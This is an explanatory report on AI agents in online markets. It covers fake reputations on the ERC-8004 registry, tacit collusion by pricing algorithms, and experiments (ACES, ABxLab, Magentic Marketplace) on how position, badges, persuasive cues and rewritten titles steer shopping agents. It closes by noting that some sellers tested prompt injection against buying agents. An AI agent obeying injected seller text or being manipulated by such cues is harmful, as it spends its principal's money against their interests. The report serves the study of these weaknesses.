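ERC-8004 is a public registry on several blockchains where agents can list themselves and receive ratings. A marketplace could use it to decide which agents to trust, though the registry isn't itself a job site. An independent study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined its records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to mid-May and found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration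 file that listed at least one service.

The ratings have worse problems. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable fakes, meaning multiple accounts acting together. Without those reviewers, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings left. These shares depend on how well the researchers' method identifies fakes. The records contain little to support the ratings in any case, since over 98% of them include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a safer payment system.

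In AI-Work, a rating has to come from a finished job or a skill test, and no single rating can add more than 1 to an agent's evidence. The ERC-8004 registry accepts almost any number as a rating. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would lower the average to zero. The registry's designers warn against simple averages and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust, but the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

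Posting a rating typically costs less than six cents. In the worked example, a newcomer had to bid below $4.80 to beat an established agent's $9. If it could fake the same reputation for a few cents, it could ask almost $9 and earn about $4 more on the first job alone. Honest newcomers would still have to bid below $4.80. If clients stopped believing the ratings, they could compare agents only on price.

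One proposed remedy is to base reputation on payments. *Anduin* (2026) describes a system that starts from the providers a buyer already pays and follows payments outward from them. Fake accounts gain nothing by praising each other, because they first have to get real money into the network the buyer trusts. In tests on payment records, the system's top suggestion was the provider the buyer paid next in 23.6% of cases.

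Clients could also check the work itself, for instance by running tests on delivered software. Chiu and colleagues expect that if such checks were cheap and perfect, reputation would be unnecessary and agents would compete on price alone. The researchers suspect that prices would then fall even faster than they did with open bids.

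## Ranking rules aimed at sellers' pricing software

AI-Work's scoring formula got language models to charge less for their labor. A marketplace can apply a similar rule to software that sets the prices of goods, which may benefit shoppers. Many Amazon sellers already set their prices with programs called repricers. An opinion article in The Sling argues that repricers can keep prices high without contact between sellers, because the programs follow common strategies.

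### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Economists often study this with Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation here means the prices that all sellers charged in the previous period. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. It then corrects the estimate for the price it chose:

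new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the program earns 8 this period, and its best estimate for the next situation is 110. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 101.9.

Although the formula contains nothing about cooperating with a rival, both programs can settle on high prices over many rounds. If a price cut today leads the rival's program to cut its price tomorrow, the next situation is worth less, so the program lowers its estimate of the value of cutting. The result is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) notes that this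 is unlikely to violate antitrust law, because the programs are only responding to profits. It also cites a study of German gas stations that linked pricing software to higher markups.

Learning programs don't always raise prices. *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that several types often keep prices above the competitive level when demand is stable. When demand changes suddenly, they do worse in one standard market model and earn inflated profits in another. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), the programs choose an advertising bid as well as a price. They learn to bid less against each other, and prices can end up below the competitive level when shoppers find searching a burden. The platform loses advertising revenue, and if it raises its minimum bid, the programs coordinate on even lower bids.

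### Rewarding sellers who cut prices

In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied whether a platform can break up tacit collusion by changing which sellers it shows. Their simpler rule shows each shopper only the few cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, they cut prices to cost in order to be shown, and shoppers gain as long as the platform hides no more than about 63% of sellers. If sellers collude fully, the rule lowers prices a little, but shoppers lose more from the smaller choice than they save.

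After a seller cuts its price, the second rule also rewards it in later periods. The platform shows the cheapest seller and keeps showing it until that seller raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin, so a rival can't take the place back by charging a cent less.

Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product that 100 shoppers a week will buy at any price up to $20. Under the simpler rule, the platform shows only the cheaper offer and picks at random when prices are equal. If both sellers charge $20, each averages $500 a week in profit. A seller who cuts to $19 makes $900 that week, but the rival can respond by charging $10, and from then on neither makes a profit. A seller who cares about profit beyond the next week or two therefore earns more by staying at $20.

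Now suppose the platform protects the seller it is showing with a $6 margin. A seller who cuts to $19 makes $900 in the first week, then lowers its price to $16. To displace it, the rival would have to charge less than $10 and lose money on every sale. The price cutter can keep earning $600 a week, more than the $500 it got from colluding. Cheating is more profitable than colluding however patient the sellers are, so neither can trust the other to stay at $20. The same is true of any shared price above $10, so they compete down to cost. With a $2 margin, the price cutter would have to charge $12 to keep its place and would earn only $200 a week, so patient sellers would still collude.

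### What the simulations found

Programs that learn by trial and error may never discover this. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) had two Q-learning sellers, each with a cost of 1, choose among 15 prices until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They ran every setting 1,000 times, both for products that shoppers see as fairly distinct and for close substitutes. Consumer surplus is the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

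| | Distinct products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Programs' price without a rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Fully collusive price | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Cheapest-seller rule, change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Cheapest-seller rule, change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule, change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule, change in consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

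The dynamic rule brought the price of distinct products down to about 1.38, lower than competing sellers would charge without any rule. For close substitutes, the price fell only to about 1.48, well above the competitive price of 1.10. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues attribute the low prices to the rule preventing the programs from rotating customers between them and splitting the profits.

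The dynamic rule produced these results, its best, when the platform applied it to 96% of shoppers for distinct products and 99% for close substitutes. The other shoppers saw both sellers. Most of the benefit disappeared when the platform applied the rule to everyone. Johnson and colleagues think this is a learning problem, because a program that has no customers at any price near its current one gets no sign that it should charge less. Results were better when the programs kept track of which seller had the protected place, with consumer surplus rising by up to 50% for distinct products. A platform that wants lower prices therefore has a reason to tell sellers how its rule works.

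The dynamic rule was also more reliable. With distinct products, Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, applying each rule to 70% of shoppers. The cheapest-seller rule helped shoppers in 13% of the combinations, and the dynamic rule helped them in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%, respectively.

A platform might still not want to use such a rule. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale gains if lower prices bring more sales, but one that takes a percentage also earns less on each sale. In these simulations, revenue per shopper fell under both rules. For distinct products, the dynamic rule would make up the lost revenue only if every 1% gain in consumer surplus brought in 2% more shoppers. For close substitutes, 0.3% would be enough. The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) identifies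 cases where revenue from a percentage commission also rises, mainly when sellers' costs are so high that they charge more than the revenue-maximizing price.

Some real rankings already put downward pressure on prices. Eisfeld (2023) collected data from Expedia and found that the site tends to rank a hotel lower when it charges more. Eisfeld estimates that this lowers prices by €1.89 on average compared with a random order, which helps guests and reduces hotels' profits.

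### A platform that learns its own rule

Johnson and colleagues designed their rules by hand, but Brero and colleagues had the platform learn one. They used the same model of demand but allowed only five possible prices. Their platform sets a price cap and shows every seller at or below it, so shoppers don't have to give up variety to get low prices.

Sellers need time to adapt, so a rule that hides expensive sellers looks bad at first, when shoppers have fewer products to choose from and prices haven't fallen yet. Brero and colleagues therefore let the sellers adjust for 50,000 steps before scoring each rule on consumer surplus. Trained this way, the platform outperformed both hand-made rules and came close to the maximum possible surplus, with both sellers displayed and charging the lowest available price above cost. A platform that received a score at every step did no better than the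 dynamic rule.

The simplest version, a fixed cap just above cost, fails if costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, no seller could meet the fixed cap, so shoppers got no surplus. A cap that varied with the posted prices worked much better, provided the sellers had sometimes quoted random prices during training.

None of these experiments used language models as sellers. A language model could read a description of the rule and respond within a few rounds, whereas a Q-learning program needs thousands of rounds. It might also understand from the start that high prices benefit both sellers. In AI-Work, language models undercut each other when they could see the winning bids, but that platform had no rule to protect a model that cut its price.

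### When platform and sellers both exploit an AI buyer

Brero and colleagues reward their platform for consumer surplus. A real platform could learn to maximize its own income instead. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates this with an AI agent as the buyer. Six sellers offer products with quality scores from 0.20 to 0.90, and a formula fixes their prices between 0.32 and 0.49. The sellers compete by bidding for position and by rewriting their descriptions to appeal to AI. The platform decides how much the bids count in the ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an inferior option that makes another product look better. The platform earns only a share of the winning seller's bid.

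The platform and the sellers learn separately by Q-learning and never communicate. The buyer doesn't learn. It is an equation with fixed weights for quality, price and several biases, whose sizes Affonso took from published research, including the ACES tests of shopping agents. Compared with the quality of a fair market, where the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates, the results were:

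| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Shoppers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the separate effects added up, because the two strategies reinforce each other. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers have more profit per sale to spend on their descriptions, so good products tend to have persuasive text. If the platform sells the top positions instead, the seller of a poor product can buy one, and the product's description then works better because the agent pays more attention to the top of the list. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

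In a further test, the platform, which Affonso calls a gatekeeper, kept a fixed weight on bids while the sellers learned. The sellers' learning helped shoppers at every weight tested up to 0.67, but at a weight of 1, where quality no longer counted, it cut consumer surplus by 69%. Affonso did not test weights between 0.67 and 1, so the effect could reverse anywhere in that range.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the buyer's equation. In that equation, the best product scores only 0.054 higher than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place adds 1.30 compared with the middle of the list. If positions and descriptions were equal, the agent would pick the best product only about 6% more often than the worst. It therefore relies almost entirely on the platform to put good products first. When Affonso replaced this agent with an unbiased buyer, the extra harm from joint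 learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Tripling the weight on quality still left 10.6 points of extra harm.

"Collusion" is also a strong word for sellers buying prominence from a platform, as they do in any advertising auction. No one has to resist the temptation to undercut. Affonso's simulated platform learns to give exposure to sellers who pay, and it has no reason to limit this because dissatisfied shoppers never leave. Prices can't respond to the ranking either, which rules out the benefit that Johnson and colleagues found when a platform gives exposure to sellers who cut prices.

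### When the agent is accurate but prices change

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) assumes the reverse, that the AI judges products perfectly and human shoppers are biased. Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two of the firms and earns a commission on their sales, while the third sells elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between them. In the model's equilibrium, this is always price.

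An assistant picks the two best of the three products for each shopper, who makes the final comparison. An agent picks the best product, which the shopper approves or declines. The firms know which system is in use when they set their prices.

An accurate assistant can still leave a shopper worse off, which Guo and colleagues call the alignment paradox. Suppose a shopper values a high-quality product at $100, a middle one at $80 and a low-quality one at $40, but counts only half of any quality difference when price stands out. The platform hosts the high-quality product at $48 and the low-quality one at $19. The shopper sees the $60 difference in quality as $30, slightly more than the $29 difference in price, and buys the better product for a gain of $52. The assistant then shows the high-quality product at $46 beside the middle one at $35. The shopper now sees the $20 difference in quality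 as $10, less than the $11 difference in price, and buys the middle product for a gain of only $45, even though the best product was also listed and had become cheaper.

Delegating the choice to an agent prevents this mistake but can raise prices. Shoppers who focus too much on price force sellers to compete hard on it, whereas an agent that gives quality its full weight lets sellers of better products charge more. Suppose the platform hosts products with qualities of 1 and 0.9, the third product has a quality of 0.5, and shoppers count half of any quality difference. The paper's formulas then imply that switching from no AI to an agent raises the best product's price by 95%. If the shoppers were unbiased, the same switch would lower that price by 2%, because the third product adds competition.

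Whether consumers or the platform gain depends on which products the platform hosts. When it hosts the high- and low-quality products, an assistant always raises total consumer surplus and lowers the platform's profit, while an agent can raise both. When it hosts the high- and middle-quality products, an agent can't raise both, but an assistant sometimes can. This happens when the seller of the middle-quality product gives up on low-spending shoppers to focus on the rest. These comparisons hold only where the pricing game has a stable solution, and for some combinations of quality and bias it has none.

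If the platform can choose both the products and the type of AI, hosting the two better products and using an agent serves it at least as well as any other AI design. The AI in this model never favors products that earn more commission, so the platform can influence shoppers only through what it hosts and how much of the choice it delegates. Shoppers may still be worse off than they would be without AI.

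### Amazon's featured offer

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, Amazon chooses one of their offers as the featured offer behind the main purchase button. Walmart, Otto, Fnac and Bol.com have comparable systems, according to *Competition for Prominence*. In that paper's model, a platform maximizes its fees by featuring the retailer with the lowest price after adjusting for quality. This rule resembles those that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

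The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over how it chooses the featured offer. They allege that Amazon monitors prices on other websites and takes the featured position away from sellers who charge less there. Amazon says it shouldn't have to promote offers that are not competitively priced. As of late 2025, the federal court in Seattle had scheduled the trial for February 2027.

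Both sides describe a rule that responds to high prices, but its effect depends on what the seller does next. Suppose a seller charges $20 on Amazon, pays a 15% commission and keeps $17. On its own site, it could charge $18 and keep more. If it loses the featured offer as a result, it can cut its Amazon price to $18 and keep $15.30, or raise the price on its own site to $20. A seller that makes most of its sales on Amazon will probably raise the price on its own site. An AI agent that searches every website then can't save its principal the $2, because no one offers the lower price.

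A platform may be able to get this result without checking other websites. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025), in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing*, show that ranking sellers by past sales can have the same effect as a contract that forbids them to charge less elsewhere. A seller that offers a discount on its own site draws customers away from the platform, which lowers its ranking there. But they find that ignoring outside prices can distort a ranking, because some sellers will try to boost their sales on the platform to gain exposure. Banning platforms from considering outside prices would therefore not necessarily help shoppers.

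### AI traders on financial venues

A stock exchange can also steer trading software through its rules, which set the smallest allowed price step, which orders are filled first and how much traders see of each other's orders. Affonso suggests that joint exploitation could also occur in algorithmic trading, but the simulation contains no exchange, and none of the models of shopping platforms isolates the effect of a trading venue's design. To measure that effect, researchers could run the same AI traders under two versions of one rule and compare trading costs and profits. The results for shopping may not carry over, because traders can switch between buying and selling, and a rule that lowers prices would help them when they buy and hurt them when they sell.

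## ACES: how position, badges and ad labels change what shopping agents buy

Affonso based some of the simulated buyer's biases on tests in ACES, a mock online store where researchers can change any detail of a page and record what an AI agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used it mainly to study Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and its third version followed in December.

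### The mock store

The store covers eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and shows eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. It gives its reasons and names one item. It can't scroll, open a product page or read reviews, so ACES tests only how the agent chooses among the listings shown, whereas the CAVEAT marketplaces simulate the whole purchase. The three models ran with any reasoning mode turned off.

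On a real site, it is hard to tell whether agents buy the top listing because of its position or because the platform puts good products there. ACES separates the two by shuffling product positions on each of 500 pages per category. It also randomly changes every product's price, rating and number of reviews, and randomly assigns labels: a "Sponsored" tag to one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge to one of the rest, and a scarcity tag, such as "Only 3 remaining", to another. Shuffling makes a good product as likely to land in the bottom row as a bad one, so if agents still buy more from the top row, position must be the cause.

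### Tests with one right answer

Allouah and colleagues first checked whether agents could spot an obvious best buy. They showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Failures when one listing is 1% cheaper | Failures when one listing is rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 57.3% |
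| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed the rating test far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (6.7%). Some agents didn't notice the difference. Others noticed the cheaper listing but dismissed its price as a display error or said they preferred the standard price.

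Missing a 1% discount costs the user very little, and the three main models almost never missed a 10% discount. Missed small discounts may matter more to sellers, who have less reason to cut prices slightly if agents don't reliably respond.

### Converting a badge into a price

Most real choices involve trade-offs, such as a better rating against a lower price. To measure these, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score:

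score = position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal + random noise

The agent picks the product with the highest score. Adding x to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^x. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product that Claude would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to 24%.

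The same model gives the price increase that would cancel the badge's advantage. Claude's weight on the logarithm of price is −1.623, so the two effects balance when 1.623 × ln(new price ÷ old price) = 1.06. The new price is then e^(1.06 ÷ 1.623), or 1.92, times the old one. A mousepad priced at $20 without the badge would sell equally well at about $38.40 with it.

The table gives the equivalent price change for each feature. A minus sign means the seller would have to cut its price to make up for the feature.

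| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| Overall Pick badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| Scarcity tag | −4.6% | −6.3% | −14.5% |
| Sponsored tag | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

The largest figures are the least certain. About 95% of the randomly changed prices were between 56% and 180% of the original, so the agents rarely saw a product at double its usual price. The scarcity tag had a statistically clear effect only on Gemini.

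### Position

All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply that Claude would buy from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 59%. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left listing 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude would most often choose the listing second from the left in the top row, at 27%, and Gemini the one third from the left, at 20%. No position is best for reaching all three, but a platform that could recognize the visiting agent could rearrange the page to suit it.

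Agents show these preferences even without a picture of the page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list of products and their attributes, similar to what a platform might send an agent directly. With identical products, Claude would choose the first item 30% of the time and the last item 4%. GPT-4.1 also favored the first item, while Gemini favored the third. Telling the agents to ignore position weakened the effect in some cases but didn't remove it.

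Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) audited models choosing among five hotels and found that, on average, they recommended a hotel only 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth instead of first. Most models were nearly neutral about position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rising to about 65% when the cues it was given had little influence. Position probably matters most when an agent has little other information to choose by, which is also when choosing the wrong product harms the principal least.

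A product's position can also keep an agent from looking at it at all. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and rank had less influence on which ones they inspected. But they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. A platform that wanted to hide a good offer from such an agent might do better to put it in the middle of the list than at the bottom.

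### Ad labels and endorsements

A Sponsored tag made agents less likely to buy a product, while an Overall Pick badge made them much more likely to buy it. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label and format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored, screenshot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored, text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
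| Overall Pick, screenshot | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Overall Pick, text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |

Both labels generally had more influence in the text list, perhaps because they appeared there as explicit true-or-false fields. The exception was the Sponsored tag's effect on Gemini, which was too small to distinguish from zero in the text list.

Advertising can still increase sales, because a seller usually gets a better position along with the tag. Suppose a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance of being chosen, and its seller buys a place in the top row. Even with the tag, the screenshot estimates put its new chance at 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only 11% with Gemini. In the text list, paying to move from last place to first would lower a product's chance with GPT-4.1 from 10% to 5%.

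This gives platforms a reason to rely less on labeled ads and more on their own endorsements. Suppose a product wins 100 of every 1,000 purchases by agents running on GPT-4.1. In the screenshot store, a Sponsored tag reduces that by 20, and an Overall Pick badge raises it by 99. The seller would pay a lot for the badge and a smaller amount to have the tag removed. A platform could collect that money through a higher commission, as Booking.com does from the hotels that get its thumbs-up icon. The agent would then see no sign on the page that money had influenced the display, and the badge would make it more likely to buy the product.

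Some trust in badges could serve the principal on a real platform, which may base them on sales or return rates that the agent can't see. In ACES, the badge is random and unrelated to quality. Even on a real platform, it is hard to believe that a badge could justify Gemini paying more than twice the price. The experiment can't show how much trust would be right, because that depends on how each platform awards its badges.

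Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, also asks in its account of the study how platforms will make money from rankings if each agent responds to position differently. A platform's own badge avoids that problem because it worked on all three models.

A principal can reduce the effect of badges by changing the agent's instructions. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and said the user was price sensitive, the badge's effect in the screenshot store disappeared for Claude and GPT-4.1 and fell by 87% for Gemini. Claude and GPT-4.1 still favored the top row, though less strongly, while Gemini now slightly favored the bottom row. The agents also gave much less weight to ratings, so a principal who wanted a good product at a fair price might get a cheap, lower-rated one.

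### Market shares and model updates

Allouah and colleagues also ran each model 1,000 times per category with the original listings, changing only their positions. The models favored different products. Claude bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness watch runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each bought it in about 25%. None of the agents ever chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. If most shoppers delegated to agents like these, some sellers could lose nearly all their customers without doing anything wrong.

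Real demand would probably be less concentrated than in the experiment, where every agent was shopping for the same "typical person". Real users have different budgets and tastes and can tell their agents about them. The risk of concentrated demand is greatest for routine purchases like staplers, where people may not bother to state a preference.

A model update can also change which products agents buy. During the research, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although the listings stayed the same, the Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25 percentage points, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Preview version had slightly favored the bottom row, while the final version favored the top.

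Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row was significantly stronger in late September than in early August, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed. A seller or auditor who tests an agent once can't assume that the results will hold two months later.

### Rewriting descriptions for an agent

Sellers can also exploit an agent's preferences. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the store and the sales of all eight products. They ran the same 200 shopping trials before and after the change.

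The rewritten products gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the average gain came from a few large increases. Only six of the 24 combinations of product and buying agent showed a statistically significant increase, and chance alone would produce roughly one. The largest gains were over 20 points, well beyond what chance would explain.

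One of them went to a leather desk pad in the mousepad category. Its new title moved the size, the material and the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share rose 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. The title was still accurate, and its clearer wording may even have helped the principal. But only one seller in each category made changes. If all eight did, much of the advantage would presumably disappear. A platform could also rewrite titles for the sellers it wanted to favor.

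### The same nudges on agents and people

ACES has no human comparison group, but Cherep and colleagues gave people and agents the same choices in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their software, ABxLab, alters a web page before the agent sees it, so researchers can experiment on an existing website instead of building a new one, according to the MIT Media Lab.

Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" They tested each pair with no message, with a message on the first product, and with the same message on the second. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again after making the prices equal as well.

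The table shows how many percentage points a message added to the chance that the shopper would choose the product, for six of the 17 models and for people.

| Shopper | Ordinary pairs | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| GPT-4o | +30.7 | +62.1 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| o3 | +7.7 | +48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.4 | +9.7 |
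| People | +9.9 | Not tested |

On the ordinary pairs, the only ones people saw, just eight of the 17 models responded to the messages more than people did. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured is therefore too strong for the messages. The effects of 50 points or more come from pairs of products with the same price and rating, and people might respond more strongly to messages on those pairs too.

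The gap between models and people is wider for ratings. Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points for most models and by 5 for people, though the effect for people can't be distinguished from zero with only 30 participants. Favoring the higher-rated product may be reasonable, because a user who has stated no preference would usually want the better-rated of two similar products. But Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly. An agent that relies on ratings almost completely is also easy for a seller to manipulate with fake reviews.

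Some of the messages should count more than others. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, so choosing that product may be sensible. The most effective message said that the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. This fits the ACES result for Overall Pick and the findings of *A Cue's Hidden Price*. *A Cue's Hidden Price* estimates that, for GPT-4o, an authority cue on headphones is worth 19.8% of the price and a scarcity cue 1.6%. Agents seem to respond much more to a recommendation than to pressure to hurry.

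Order also mattered here, but often in the opposite direction. When the ratings were equal, most models favored the product they had viewed second. GPT-4.1 Nano instead chose the first product so consistently that price, rating and messages made almost no difference. The agent sees all the products at once in ACES, but here it visits them one after another. Being first may therefore help a seller on a results page but hurt it when an agent compares product pages.

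As with the price instruction in ACES, a sentence about the user made a large difference. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the messages lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents almost always chose the product with the message and paid little attention to price or rating. An agent may therefore treat a mild preference the user mentions as the only thing that matters.

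### Newer models

In a later ACES poster with the same title as the paper, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues present results for the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. The Sponsored tag still lowered a product's chances of being chosen, the platform's endorsement still raised them considerably, and the effect of position still varied by model. The third version of the paper also reports that agents have become better at finding a product that is clearly the best.

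## Magentic Marketplace: search order and the first offer

Sellers as well as customers have AI agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation that Microsoft Research released in October 2025. A customer's agent has to talk to the sellers' agents to learn what they offer, whereas the listings in ACES can't answer questions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used the simulation to study invented Mexican restaurants and home-improvement contractors. Their smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and three smaller open models.

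### One order, step by step

Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches the marketplace, which returns a list of restaurants with short descriptions. The operator decides which restaurants appear, how many, and in what order. The software's documentation, Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, lists four search methods that an experimenter can switch between.

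The descriptions read like advertisements, so the customer's agent messages some restaurants to ask about prices and seating. A restaurant's agent replies with text or with an order proposal, which lists the items and the total price. The customer's agent checks for messages from time to time. If it accepts a proposal, it pays, and the restaurant confirms the order. Every message passes through the marketplace, so an operator could also control whose proposal is waiting when the customer's agent checks.

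Bansal and colleagues gave the operator of their simulated market no profit motive, so customers lose money because agents make mistakes rather than because the operator works against them.

### How the simulation scores a purchase

Each purchase has a utility for the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

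If flautas cost $11 on average, the customer values them at $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with both amenities gives her a utility of $12. Paying $10 at one without live music gives her −$10, because the measure counts the meal as worthless. A real diner would still get some value from it, so the measure is harsh and makes a decline in accuracy look larger. For example, if every customer paid the average price, welfare would fall by two-thirds when the share of suitable purchases fell from 90% to 63%.

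### Better search and longer lists

Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of search. In the ideal version, the marketplace gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request. In the realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and received results matched on menu items, ten to a page.

With ideal search, GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest welfare possible. With realistic search, the commercial models did worse, but they still outperformed a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities, which agents can ask about. The open models generally lost more when search became realistic. Qwen3-14B, an open model, did badly with both kinds of search, sometimes because it stopped before paying and sometimes because it bought indiscriminately.

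The researchers then increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. The table shows approximate figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post for the larger restaurant market, where the highest possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
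| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

The text of the post gives GPT-5's final welfare as 1,400, but the post's chart and the 44% decline reported in the paper both suggest about 1,100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, which may have hurt its performance.

Contacting more businesses didn't prevent the decline. Gemini messaged nearly every business and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, while GPT-4.1 contacted only a few and seems to have guessed well. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive before the good ones. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, an operator could make some agents choose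 worse by showing them more results, while appearing to be generous.

### Dishonest sellers

The businesses write the descriptions that appear in search results, and Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when a business cheats in its description. Some descriptions included false awards or fake customer reviews, and others included scare stories about competitors. The most aggressive used prompt injection, in a milder and a stronger form.

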